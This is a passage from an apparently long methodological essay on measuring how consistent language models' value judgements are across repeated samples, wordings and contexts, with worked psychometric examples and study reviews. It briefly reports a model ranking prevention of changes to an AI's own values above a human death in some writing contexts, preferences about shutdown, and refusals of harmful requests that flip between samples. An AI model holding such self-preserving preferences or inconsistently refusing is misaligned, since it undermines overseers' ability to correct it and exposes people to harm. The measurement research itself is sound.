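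Harry and colleagues attribute this to differences in calibration and note that each post's overall profile across the 26 dimensions looked similar under both methods. Calibration is not a convincing explanation, because a correlation stays the same if one method scores everything higher or uses a wider range. The profiles could look similar because both methods give most posts roughly the same profile. Such a weak correlation between two measures of the same thing suggests a lot of error, so the 72–74% is best read as an upper limit on how much context mattered. Harry and Feng later acknowledge in *Personas Are Not People* (2026) that the figure still includes measurement noise.

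### The same question, four weeks apart

The doctor repeated one question word for word, and the nearest equivalent for people is a survey that asks the same participants the same questions twice. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) analysed such a survey in *Item-Mean Surrogates*. They wanted to know how well language models can imitate particular people, so they needed to know how far a person's answers can be predicted at all. More than 2,000 people had answered questions about subjects such as personality and economic preferences, then answered some of them again, typically about four weeks later.

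For each question, Ahn and colleagues subtracted the average answer from each individual answer. If the average is 60 on a 100-point scale and a respondent answers 80, her deviation is +20. If she answers 74 the next time, it is +14. Across 49 questions, 61.2% of the variance in these deviations was stable across both occasions, and 38.8% was noise.

If the deviations follow a bell curve, these figures imply that about 29% of answers would move from one side of the average to the other between the two occasions. Two draws from the doctor's model disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). The 29% is an average over many questions, some of which people find easy, while the 42% comes from a single hard case the doctor chose, so the difference doesn't show that the model is less consistent than people. A person whose view is close to the average would also cross it far more often than someone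 with a strong opinion.

Ahn and colleagues then divided the stable part in two. Only 6.4 of the 61.2 percentage points came from a general tendency to give higher or lower answers than other people, and the other 54.8 came from lasting views on particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes coriander. People can therefore be quite stable without being uniform, which is a reason not to expect a model to be equally honest in every dilemma. However, the 6.4 points do not measure how general people's values are, because the questions covered many unrelated subjects and someone who values honesty has no reason to give high answers to all of them.

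### Whether a redraw is a state or an error

People vary a great deal and still have traits. This doesn't by itself show that we can attribute values to a model whose answers vary, although that conclusion may be right, because asking a person again and sampling a model again are different kinds of repetition.

| | A person asked again after four weeks | A model sent the same prompt again |
|---|---|---|
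| Situation | Mood, company and recent events differ | The text is identical |
| Memory of the first answer | Possible | None in a new conversation |
| Lasting change | She may have changed her mind | None, unless the provider has replaced the model |
| Sources of variation | State, error and change of opinion | The random draw, and slight rounding |

Most of what psychologists count as state is absent from the right-hand column. Something in the situation explains why the nurse is guarded with an anxious family, but nothing in the situation differs between two draws from the model. Harry and Feng describe human behaviour as the sum of a stable level, a response to the situation, and noise. In their analysis of simulated people, they give sampling randomness its own noise term, separate from the response to the situation. Variation between draws therefore belongs with $\epsilon$, not $\sigma$,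 in the equation of latent state-trait theory. The counterpart of a human state is the change in a model's answer distribution when the wording or the context changes.

Treating variation between samples as measurement noise partly supports the view that models have stable values, since psychologists respond to a noisy instrument by taking more measurements, not by concluding that the trait is missing. But it also rules out a flattering comparison with human flexibility. If a person's advice varies because she notices that one patient is frightened and another is not, that may be a sign of good judgement. When a model's one-word answer varies between samples from the same prompt, the variation cannot be a response to anything about the patient.

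Calling the draw an error is not quite accurate either. An error in a questionnaire makes the recorded score differ from the person's real view, as when the nurse misreads the scale, and she could correct it by checking the form. When the sampler drew "hide", the model had no other answer that could have been misreported.

The classification is harder still when a model reasons before it answers. In the earlier example of the recalled wish, the model answered "tell" in 97% of draws when its reasoning mentioned the patient's request and in 7% when it did not. The total variance is again 0.21, of which 0.17 comes from whether the reasoning mentioned the request and 0.04 from the remaining variation. About 81% of the variance therefore resembles the effect of a human state, because people also give different advice depending on what is on their minds. When the model gives a one-word answer without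 reasoning first, that share is zero.

Fleeson's averages also differ mathematically from the model's. He found that people's weekly averages are stable, which was not guaranteed, because people can change from one week to the next. The model's rate of "tell" answers has to settle, so finding about 70% in two successive batches of 1,000 answers confirms only that the setup did not change, and is not a discovery about the model's character comparable to Fleeson's 0.9. A closer equivalent would be to measure several models in two different sets of everyday situations and see whether those that were more honest in the first set were also more honest in the second.

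### Comparing people and models on the same scale

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, repeatedly gave personality questionnaires to people and to language models. They report that the models' scores varied significantly more than the human scores and were more sensitive to external inputs. They propose that a model's personality is "input-driven and distributed" rather than a fixed structure like a human's.

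Psychologists usually report human stability as a retest correlation, which measures whether people keep their positions relative to one another. It therefore depends on how much people differ from each other as well as on how much each person fluctuates. A single model tested many times has a spread of scores but no retest correlation, because the correlation requires scores from more than one test-taker.

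A retest correlation depends on how much the members of a group differ from one another, as well as on how much each one fluctuates. Suppose a group of people have long-run scores with a standard deviation of 9 points, and each person's score fluctuates from test to test with a standard deviation of 3. Their retest correlation is 81/(81 + 9), or 0.9. If a group of language models fluctuate by the same amount but their long-run scores have a standard deviation of only 1 point, their retest correlation is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. The correlations would make the models look much less stable than the people, even though each model is as steady as each person.

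Comparing the fluctuations themselves, in points on the same questionnaire, avoids this problem but leaves others. A person may remember her first answers and repeat them to seem consistent, which makes her look steadier than she is, while a model in a new conversation can't remember its earlier answers. The researcher can also reduce the model's spread by lowering the temperature, but has no equivalent setting for human participants.

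Wang and colleagues' second study is more informative about the kind of stability that matters for values. They reworded the questionnaire items and found that the models' responses were highly sensitive to the changes. The tests date from May 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current models. Still, sampling noise is a poor explanation for a consistent shift when the wording changes. People can also take the same reworded questionnaires, which allows a comparison with models. No such comparison is possible for repeated samples from an identical prompt, because it would require returning a person to exactly the same state of mind, as God does with Alice.

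## How to measure consistency across samples

The doctor's 20 answers all came from one prompt, so they measure only how much the model's answer to that prompt varies. A stable value should also show up with other wordings and in other situations. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, distinguishes three kinds of reliability. Test–retest reliability is agreement between repeated answers to the same prompt, parallel-forms reliability is agreement between answers to equivalent wordings, and internal consistency is agreement between answers to different questions about the same attribute. Sampling one prompt a thousand times measures test–retest reliability very precisely but doesn't measure the other two.

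A fuller study has seven steps:

1. Fix the bearer and the settings.
2. Choose the dilemmas.
3. Write several wordings of each dilemma.
4. Draw several answers to each wording, each in a new conversation.
5. Score the answers.
6. Split the variance between dilemmas, wordings and draws.
7. Report the results with the settings that produced them.

### The bearer and the settings

What must stay the same between samples depends on what the values are attributed to. If the claim is about the assistant in any conversation, each sample needs a new conversation with the same instructions. If the claim is about one conversation, the researcher can save it and sample many continuations from the same point. Repeating the question within a conversation is a poor substitute, because the model may just be staying consistent with its first answer.

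Temperature is harder to choose. At temperature 0, one call per wording is nearly enough, although rounding can still reverse a near tie. The researcher can therefore use the saved calls to test more dilemmas and wordings, and sampling noise can't hide the effect of a wording. But a model that gives "tell" a probability of 0.51 looks exactly like one that gives it 0.99. Messing (2026) notes in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that temperature 0 may also commit a reasoning model to early tokens that don't represent its usual range of answers. Lin warns that the settings with the highest test–retest reliability may be the least like ordinary use.

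Deployment settings are the better default for testing claims about how a model treats its users. An additional run at temperature 0 can find wordings that reverse the model's preferred answer with little compute. For one-word answers, reading the probability directly from an open model can replace sampling. This doesn't work when the model reasons first, because the probability of the final word then depends on the particular reasoning that came before it.

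The instructions given with a question also matter. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, sent about 1.35 million requests to ten models, each as a new single message at temperature 1, without tools. Eight of the models received no system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. Omitting the system prompt removes one source of variation, but many users talk to models that have one, so a claim about a product needs to be tested with that product's system prompt.

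Researchers should record what the model did, because it may differ from what they requested. When Huang asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a low level of reasoning, it wrote no reasoning in 96.5% of calls. He also documents a model whose behaviour changed while its name stayed the same. Researchers should record the hardware too. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports, from tests on several GPUs, that rounding most affects token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, so the doctor's 0.70 may shift slightly between servers.

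### Dilemmas and wordings

Suppose a new wording adds 1 to the difference between the model's scores for "tell" and "hide". In the doctor's case, this raises the probability of "tell" from 0.70 to 0.86. In an easier case, where the model already gives "tell" 0.99, the same shift raises it only to 0.996. Huang therefore points out that any model tested only on easy dilemmas would look unaffected by wording, however much the wording shifted its scores.

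Close cases are best for finding out what can influence a model, but they overstate how often its advice would change in ordinary use. Estimating that rate requires a sample of the questions people actually ask. A study can include both kinds of question if it reports their results separately.

Published dilemmas make it easier to compare results with earlier work, but the model may have seen them in training, so steady answers may come from memory. New dilemmas reduce this risk. The dilemmas should also cover the whole range of the claim. Lin criticises studies of moral reasoning that use only variants of the trolley problem, in which someone must decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several. To test whether a model values honesty in general, a study should combine the doctor's question with dilemmas from other areas, such as selling a used car or correcting the accounts.

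The choice of questions adds uncertainty even when the model answers each one the same way every time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this data noise and distinguishes it from prediction noise, which comes from drawing different answers to the same question. Drawing more answers per question reduces only prediction noise.

Different wordings of a question must have the same meaning. Messing requires the task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method to stay constant across wordings. In one of his tests, on a set of multiple-choice questions, differences between four wordings accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the estimated average score. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many answers were cut off. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the share to 70%.

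Deciding whether two wordings are equivalent sometimes takes judgement. "Hide it from her" and "protect her from it" describe the same act, but "protect" suggests that the act is kind. Researchers should include both if they want to test whether such language changes the model's answers, and leave "protect" out if they want only neutral paraphrases. It is best to decide before seeing any answers, because afterwards it is tempting to dismiss a wording that produced an inconvenient answer as not equivalent.

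The order of the options should vary too. Suppose the model answers "tell" 90% of the time when "tell" comes first and 50% when "hide" comes first. The average, 70%, estimates its leaning with the effect of order balanced out, and the 40-percentage-point difference measures that effect. Huang applies this approach to several features at once, combining each order with each form of the question to separate their effects.

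### Drawing and scoring the answers

Each draw needs a new conversation and, if the software allows it, a new seed. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, completed each full round of the design before starting the next, so running out of money would have left whole rounds missing instead of scattered gaps. This order also keeps a change in the model from affecting some wordings much more than others. To detect such a change, Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, recommends comparing the first half of the answers with the second.

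One-word answers are easy to score, but they force a choice and may reflect a preference for a particular word or for an option's place in the list. A rating from 1 to 7 captures how strongly the model favors an option. Free text is closest to ordinary use, but a person or a program has to decide what each answer recommends.

Another language model can classify a model's answers well if the task is simple. Huang let the tested models state their decisions in their own words and had judge models from two families classify them. The judges agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both had scored. In each of the 159 disagreements, one judge found that the answer committed to a decision and the other found that it didn't.

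Judges can also err mainly in one direction. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against lists of points. The model credited answers with 10.4% of the points they lacked but overlooked only 0.1% of the points they contained. Comparing a sample of the judge's decisions with known correct ones reveals this kind of bias.

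Refusals and unclear answers need their own categories. If the doctor had sent 25 requests and received 14 "tell" answers, six "hide" answers and five refusals, the model would have chosen "tell" in 70% of the replies that gave a decision but only 56% of all replies. Hung found that the refusal rate depended on the question format as well as the model, so leaving refusals out can distort a comparison between formats.

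### Measures for a single prompt

Several measures summarise the doctor's 20 answers.

| Measure | Calculation for 14 "tell" and 6 "hide" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Modal share: the share of the most common answer | 14/20 | 0.70 |
| Pairwise agreement: the chance that two draws give the same answer | 0.70² + 0.30² | 0.58 |
| Entropy: how unpredictable the answer is, in bits | −0.70 log₂ 0.70 − 0.30 log₂ 0.30 | 0.88 |
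| 95% Wilson interval for the rate of "tell" | Formula below | 0.48 to 0.85 |

The modal share is the easiest measure to understand, but it tends to overstate consistency in small samples because the researcher picks the most common answer after seeing the results. A model that chose between two options at random would have an average modal share of about 0.59 in 20 draws, not 0.50. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of moral judgements about healthcare, uses this measure with ten draws per condition. It gives 20% as the chance level for a five-point scale, but random answers would have an average modal share of about 38%. The models' median shares of 63% to 84% are still well above that.

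With two options, pairwise agreement has a lower limit of 0.50. The 0.58 in the table is the expected agreement if the true rate of "tell" is exactly 0.70. The doctor's 20 answers form 190 pairs, of which 106 match, or 0.56. Squaring the observed shares gives a slightly higher figure because it also pairs each answer with itself.

Entropy is 0 bits if every answer is the same and 1 bit if two answers are equally common. It drops slowly at first as one answer becomes more common. A 70–30 split still has 88% of the maximum, while 19 matching answers out of 20 have an entropy of 0.29 bits. With only two options, all three measures follow from the same number, so reporting more than one adds no information. With more options, they can differ. If the six dissenting answers split evenly between "hide" and "ask her first", the modal share stays at 0.70, but entropy rises to 1.18 bits. None of the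 three shows which answer the model favours, so a model that answered "hide" 14 times would get identical scores.

The Wilson interval contains the true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. With $\hat p$ as the observed share, $n$ as the number of draws and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, its ends are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

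The doctor's interval just includes 0.50, so her answers do not quite rule out an even split, though they do rule out a model that answers "tell" only 30% of the time. The simpler textbook interval, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, runs from 0.50 to 0.90. It fails badly when all 20 answers are "tell", because its width is then zero, which would mean that the model never answers "hide". The Wilson interval for 20 out of 20 runs from 0.84 to 1. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small samples.

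A researcher can use the textbook formula to choose the number of draws in advance. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) assumes the worst case, a true rate of 0.50, and uses a margin of error of 15 percentage points, which requires 43 observations. A margin of 10 points requires 97, and 5 points requires 385. Some researchers instead check when their estimates settle. In *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026), this happened after about 20 samples per question, and the researchers used 30 to be safe. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) reports that intervals for benchmark scores narrowed quickly over the first ten runs and slowly after that. The numbers from these last two papers suit the tasks they studied and are not general rules.

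### Why the intraclass correlation can mislead

With several dilemmas, researchers often report an intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of total variance that comes from lasting differences between the things measured. Here those things are dilemmas:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{variance between dilemmas}}{\text{variance between dilemmas} + \text{variance between draws}}$$

The doctor can't calculate it from one dilemma. Suppose she tests two models on ten dilemmas, scoring an honest answer as 1 and any other answer as 0. The first model answers honestly 99% of the time in every dilemma. The second does so 99% of the time in five dilemmas and 1% of the time in the other five.

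| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that two draws on the same dilemma agree | 98% | 98% |
| Variance between draws | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Variance between dilemmas | 0 | 0.2401 |
| ICC | 0 | 0.96 |

Both models are equally steady across samples of the same dilemma. The first is far more consistently honest, but its intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0 because knowing the dilemma does not help predict its answer. The ICC falls when the dilemmas produce similar average answers, even if the answers to each dilemma vary little between samples.

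Reliability coefficients fall when the items being scored differ little from one another, an effect psychometricians call range restriction. Zhu simulated a judge with a fixed error rate of 4.72% and varied only how much the scored answers differed in quality. A common reliability coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. Real data show a similar pattern. Żatuchin counted the brands that models recommended and calculated a related coefficient for five runs, which was 0.96 across 250 different questions but only 0.27 across five versions of one question about gifts.

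A high ICC is desirable when a model should respond differently to different dilemmas, but an ICC near 0 may be desirable when the claim is that the model always behaves in a certain way. Reporting the two variances alongside the ICC lets readers distinguish a steady model with uniform answers from an erratic one.

### A worked generalizability study

Generalizability theory extends the ICC to several sources of variance at once. A generalizability study first estimates how much each source contributes, and a decision study then predicts how reliable other designs would be.

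Suppose a researcher has ten dilemmas about telling patients the truth. She writes five wordings of each and samples four ratings per wording, which takes 200 calls. The ratings run from 1 ("certainly hide it") to 7 ("certainly tell her"). The variances in this example are invented.

| Source | Variance | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemma | 1.20 | The model favours telling more strongly in some cases than in others, across wordings |
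| Dilemma by wording | 0.40 | A wording raises the rating in one case and lowers it in another |
| Draw | 0.60 | Ratings differ when the prompt is identical |

She can work these out from the inside outwards:

1. Among the four ratings for the same wording of the same dilemma, the average variance is 0.60. This is the draw variance.
2. She averages each set of four ratings. Within a dilemma, these averages vary between wordings with a variance of 0.55, after she has removed any shift that a wording causes in all dilemmas alike. Draws account for 0.60/4, or 0.15, which leaves 0.40 for the dilemma-by-wording variance.
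3. She averages all 20 ratings for each dilemma. These averages have a variance of 1.31. Wordings and draws account for 0.55/5, or 0.11, which leaves 1.20 for the dilemmas.

With real data, the subtraction can give a negative variance estimate, which researchers usually set to zero, as in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026).

The generalizability coefficient is the share of variance in the averages that comes from the dilemmas themselves. With $n_w$ wordings and $n_r$ draws per wording, it is

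$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{dilemma}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{dilemma}} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{dilemma by wording}}}{n_w} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{\text{draw}}}{n_w n_r}}$$

It is roughly the correlation we would expect between the dilemmas' scores in this study and their scores in a second study with new wordings and new samples.

| Design for each dilemma | Calls | Calculation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
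| 1 wording, 1 draw | 1 | 1.20/(1.20 + 0.40 + 0.60) | 0.55 |
| 1 wording, 20 draws | 20 | 1.20/(1.20 + 0.40 + 0.03) | 0.74 |
| 5 wordings, 4 draws each | 20 | 1.20/(1.20 + 0.08 + 0.03) | 0.92 |
| 20 wordings, 1 draw each | 20 | 1.20/(1.20 + 0.02 + 0.03) | 0.96 |

Extra draws cannot remove variance due to wording, so even a million draws of one wording would not raise the coefficient above 1.20/1.60, or 0.75. Spreading the same 20 calls across five wordings gives a much higher coefficient.

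Twenty wordings with one draw each would do better still, but writing 20 equivalent wordings is hard. With only one draw per wording, the researcher also couldn't separate the variance due to wording from the variance due to sampling. A sensible compromise is to use at least two draws per wording in a pilot, then spread the main study over as many good wordings as possible.

Real studies can show the same pattern. Hung measured models' preferences about things like shutdown and free time, using five question formats and five repeats. For the five models with complete data, the coefficient was 0.348. His decision study predicts that doubling the repeats would raise it only to 0.378, while doubling the formats would raise it to 0.516. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports a coefficient of 0.018. Unlimited additional test items would raise it only to 0.021, but unlimited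 variation in the text around them would raise it to 0.541.

Other factors can matter more than prompt wording. When Messing analysed a safety benchmark, the choice of judge model accounted for 43.8% of the variance and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Adding judges would have helped much more there than adding wordings. Only a pilot can show where the variance in a particular study comes from.

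Żatuchin offers a rule for using a pilot to set the number of draws. The number needed to reach a coefficient of 0.80 is four times the draw variance divided by the variance between prompts. If the researcher in the example used a single wording, the variance between its prompts would be 1.20 + 0.40, or 1.60, and the rule would give 4 × 0.60/1.60, or 1.5 draws. Two draws would be enough to show how the dilemmas rank under that wording, but not whether they would rank the same way under another.

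The coefficient in the table also excludes shifts that a wording causes equally in all the ratings, because they don't change the ranking. These shifts do matter for a claim about a level, such as "the model departs from honesty in at most 20% of answers", so the dependability index adds their variance to the denominator. If that variance were 0.20, the index would be 0.66 for 20 draws of one wording and 0.89 for five wordings with four draws each. Neither figure is the probability that a pass-or-fail decision is correct. Zhu calculated index values between 0.54 and 0.68 for a scorer that never made a mistake.

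### Planning for rare departures

When a value is supposed to work as a limit, the rate of exceptions matters more than the average. Suppose a model refuses all of 300 independent requests for help with a nerve agent. If its true rate of helping were 1%, the chance of 300 refusals in a row would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. The 300 refusals are therefore still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a rate near 1%, which would mean about 10,000 failures in a million such requests.

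If $n$ independent draws contain no departures, the upper limit on the departure rate is about $3/n$. A researcher therefore needs about 3,000 draws without a departure to show that the rate is below 0.1%, and more if the tolerated rate is lower.

The draws also have to be independent samples of whatever the claim covers. Suppose the 300 requests consist of ten wordings sent 30 times each. The results show that the model rarely fails on those ten wordings, but if 26% of all possible wordings always made it fail, there would still be about a 5% chance of picking ten that did not. Sending 300 different wordings once each is a much better test of the average failure rate across wordings. Even this does not show how the model would respond to someone who searched for a wording that makes it fail.

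The same caution applies to perfect scores. In one test in *Notes2Skills* (2026), an AI system chose the right action for all 22 laboratory files, with five runs per file. The 95% interval is 85% to 100%, because it is calculated from the 22 files, not the 110 runs.

### Reporting the result

A study should give enough detail for readers to repeat it and see what could have changed the result, including the model version, dates, decoding settings, system prompt, full wordings of the dilemmas, number of dilemmas and draws, scoring method and number of refusals. It should also report the rates for each dilemma and wording alongside the overall average, because the average can hide a wording that always makes the model depart from its usual choice.

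Intervals should reflect every source of variance that matters to the claim. With 2,000 draws of her single prompt, the doctor could report 70% give or take two percentage points, even if another wording would have given 55%. Messing demonstrated the problem with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models. He calculated 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt. With 100 comparisons the intervals performed reasonably well, but with 2,000 they contained the correct value only 78% of the time, because the additional data had narrowed them around the average for that judge and prompt.

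Reliability coefficients should also be reported with intervals. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a coefficient of 0.251 for a set of safety benchmarks, based on five models. Its 95% interval runs from 0.000 to 0.879, so the benchmarks might be anywhere from useless to very good for ranking models.

### Errors and their direction

Some mistakes make a model look steadier than it is, and others make it look more erratic.

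| Error | Effect |
|---|---|
| Treating identical answers at temperature 0 as proof of stability | Overstates stability |
| Averaging over two opposed clusters | Overstates stability |
| Counting paraphrases as disagreement | Understates stability |
| Random mistakes by the scorer | Usually understate stability |
| Combining answers from different model versions | Usually understates stability |
| Treating repeated draws as separate participants | Overstates precision |
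| Treating reliability as validity | Overstates the case for the value |

Suppose half of a model's ratings are 2 and half are 6. The average will be close to 4 in every large batch, although the model never gives that rating. A chart of all the ratings would show the two clusters. Opposite effects of wording can also cancel out. Huang found that one Gemini model seemed almost unaffected by the form of a yes-or-no question, but he attributed this to two large biases, one towards "no" and one towards whichever option came first.

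Comparing the exact text of answers understates consistency. Twenty long replies may all advise the doctor to tell the patient without any two being identical, so a word-for-word comparison would show no agreement. The researcher should compare the recommendations instead.

Scorer mistakes can make a model look more or less consistent than it is, depending on their pattern. If a scorer misreads 5% of answers at random, two answers from a model that always recommends telling will appear to match only about 90% of the time. If the scorer instead reads a tenth of all "hide" answers as "tell", a true "tell" rate of 70% will appear as 73%, making the model look more consistent, while a true rate of 30% will appear as 37%, making it look less consistent. Scoring the same answers twice can expose random mistakes, but not mistakes the scorer makes both times.

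A model can also be perfectly consistent for the wrong reason, for example if it always picks the first option and the doctor always lists "tell" first. On the 22 laboratory files in *Notes2Skills*, a simplified version of the system chose the same action for a given file in all five runs, but its choices matched the correct actions no better than chance.

*Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reliable tests, which give repeatable results, from valid ones, which capture what they are meant to measure. Reliability limits how much evidence of validity a researcher can find because, as Lin explains, a measure's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. In the worked study, that limit is 0.74 for a single draw and 0.96 for five wordings with four draws each. The second design makes it possible to detect a strong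 relationship between the ratings and honest behaviour, if there is one. To test for that relationship, the researcher would have to check whether the ratings rise when the patient has asked to hear everything, and whether they predict what the model writes when the doctor asks for a draft letter to the patient.

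## What repeated-sampling studies have found

Random sampling usually leaves a model's overall pattern of choices almost unchanged. Changing the task in which a question appears can affect that pattern much more. Individual answers vary more than the overall pattern, and in some tasks a model often gives different answers to the same question, even at temperature 0.

### Writing context, wording and temperature

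In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) compared these sources of variation directly. They collected more than 1.2 million choices between two options from five models, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6. In four of the five conditions, the choice was part of a writing task: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. In the fifth, the model received only the question and could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing.

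The first experiment asked models to compare countries, such as which has cooler people or is more democratic. It covered 15 countries and six questions, with 20 repeats in each context and the options shown in both orders. For each question, the researchers tested whether the choices differed significantly between two contexts. They then ran the same test on Llama-3.3-70B with paraphrased prompts and with six temperatures from 0 to 1.

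| What changed (Llama-3.3-70B) | Significant comparisons | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Writing context | 22 of 60 (37%) | 3 |
| Paraphrase | 3 of 30 (10%) | 1.5 |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) | 7.5 |

A test with a 5% threshold gives a false positive in about one of every 20 comparisons where there is no real effect, so the temperature result is what chance would produce. The paraphrase result is not clearly different from chance either. If the 30 tests were independent and there were no real effect, at least three would still come out significant about 19% of the time. Only the effect of context is clearly larger than chance would produce.

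Context also affected the other models' choices. It changed them significantly in 33 of 60 comparisons for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most sensitive model, and in 15 of 60 for Llama-3.1-8B, the least sensitive. Even on questions with factual answers, about democracy and life expectancy, choices shifted in 31% of comparisons, versus 40% for matters of taste.

The test is better at detecting effects of context than of temperature. The researchers kept only the roughly 80% of choices that stayed the same when they swapped the options, which probably removed many close calls. The test also pools all 105 pairs of countries and checks for a consistent shift in one direction. A higher temperature pulls every lopsided choice towards an even split, and these movements partly cancel out when the favoured country is listed first in some pairs and second in others. The 5% figure therefore shows that temperature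 did not push the model towards particular countries, but individual answers may still have changed.

In the second experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes, such as preventing a death in a given region, receiving a sum of money, saving 100 elephants or stopping an AI system's shutdown. For each context, the researchers used the model's choices to score every outcome, following a method from Mazeika and colleagues. The ratio of two scores gives an exchange rate, such as how many lives in one region the model treats as equal to one life in another.

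For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. For example, an outcome worth two of another in one context might be worth almost five in another context. Some of this spread must be noise, since the highest of five estimates would exceed the lowest even if context had no effect. The average shift between two contexts was smaller, a factor of 1.55.

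The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed across contexts. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.96, largely because models put saving lives above receiving money, and receiving money above debt, whatever they were writing. Most of the instability was within categories such as human life and animal welfare, though it could still matter a great deal. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing a change to an AI's own values above preventing one person's death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video blog, and for none in the other three contexts.

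Trhlik and colleagues conclude that preferences measured in one context may not hold in another. They don't determine whether the model's preferences changed or only its guess about what the user wanted to read. The second explanation is plausible for the video blog, because the model was writing words for the user to speak, which need not reflect its own preferences. But the bare question also pushed answers in a particular direction, so it was not a neutral baseline that revealed the model's real views. All five models favoured richer countries more under the bare question than they did on average across contexts.

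### Studies in which temperature made little difference

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 224 short scenarios about cultural values. Each scenario offers two legitimate courses of action. Half set obedience against personal freedom, and half set religious tradition against secular thinking. Eleven models answered at temperature 0 and at the temperature their developer recommends, and none of their average scores differed significantly between the two settings.

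This result is weaker evidence than it seems. When the same eleven models answered in Russian, their scores moved by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than 20 times the largest difference between repeated runs in one language. Yet none of these shifts was significant when the researchers corrected for multiple tests and treated scenarios, not single responses, as the unit of analysis. The test could therefore also miss a small effect of temperature.

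Changing the temperature reordered the models only slightly. Their rankings at the two temperatures correlated at 0.97 for obedience and freedom and 0.99 for religion and secularism, compared with a typical correlation of 1.00 between two halves of the runs at a single temperature.

The role a model played had a much larger effect. On average, models chose the freer or more secular option 57% of the time when they acted as an agent for someone and 80% when they judged another person's behaviour. The subject mattered about as much. Models chose that option 55% of the time on scientific topics and 76% on family life. Some of these differences may come from the scenarios themselves, because each combination of role, subject and value had a different one.

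*Knowing But Not Doing* reports a similar result for temperature. The researchers took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had two language models write possible actions, each meant to express one of Schwartz's ten types of value, such as tradition or security. They combined the actions into 15,000 four-option questions and tested four models at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. Temperature made no significant difference to how often the models chose the actions for each value.

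*Knowing But Not Doing* used a chi-squared test, which assumes that the three sets of answers are independent samples. If they were independent and temperature had no effect, the test statistic would average 18. The four models' values were between 1.1 and 5.9, too low to be plausible for independent samples. This is probably because the questions were the same each time, which makes the totals more alike than the test assumes. The totals were very similar, but many individual answers could still have changed. If 500 answers moved from tradition to security and another 500 moved the other way, the totals would be identical.

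### Rankings that differ at temperature 0

Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, found much more variation. They asked 12 models to rank 140 moral statements by priority, then sorted each ranking into nine columns of fixed sizes. Psychologists use this format, called a Q-sort, to study how a person weighs many statements against each other. Each model produced ten rankings at temperature 0 and ten at 0.7.

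GPT-5.1's rankings had an average pairwise correlation of only 0.47 at temperature 0 and 0.48 at temperature 0.7. The temperature setting cannot explain this instability in GPT-5.1 or in most of the other models. Six of the 12 models were more consistent at 0.7 than at 0, four were equally consistent, and two were less consistent.

The length and difficulty of the task are a better explanation. A list of 140 statements contains 9,730 pairs, and many are close to ties. For example, one statement condemns breaking a promise for personal advantage, and another condemns betraying a friend's trust for personal gain. As in the Feynman texts, a rounding difference at one near-tie can change everything that follows. Some providers may also not have applied the temperature the researchers requested.

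A low correlation between single rankings is compatible with a stable average. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in psychometrics, predicts how closely the average of ten rankings would match the average of another ten:

$$\frac{10 \times 0.47}{1 + 9 \times 0.47} \approx 0.90$$

This correlation is close to the one Fleeson found between people's weekly averages. A single ranking would make GPT-5.1 seem erratic, but an average of ten would make it seem quite steady.

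The rankings were much less steady when the wording changed. Zheng and colleagues paraphrased the prompt for GPT-5.1 and collected three rankings per wording. If wording had made no difference, the averages of three should have correlated at about 0.73, by the same formula. They correlated at 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at temperature 0.7. This was a small check on a single model, but it suggests that wording affected the ranking far more than repetition did. So although this study seems the most damaging to the idea of stable values, its results fit the view of Trhlik and colleagues that sampling is not the main problem.

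### Refusals that change between samples

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) examined refusals, where a single different answer can do harm. He sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, using five seeds at each of four temperatures, for 20 responses per request. A language model classified each response as a refusal, partial help or full help. Larsen called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of the 20 responses fell into the same category. By that standard, the doctor's question, with 14 matching answers, would also be unstable.

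For Llama 3.1 8B, 14.3% of the requests were unstable with the first judge and 10.4% with a second judge model. With the second judge, the figures for all four models ranged from 6.7% to 12.0%. When Larsen merged partial help with either refusal or full help, the average fell from 10.2% to about 5%, so roughly half of the instability involved the boundaries of partial help.

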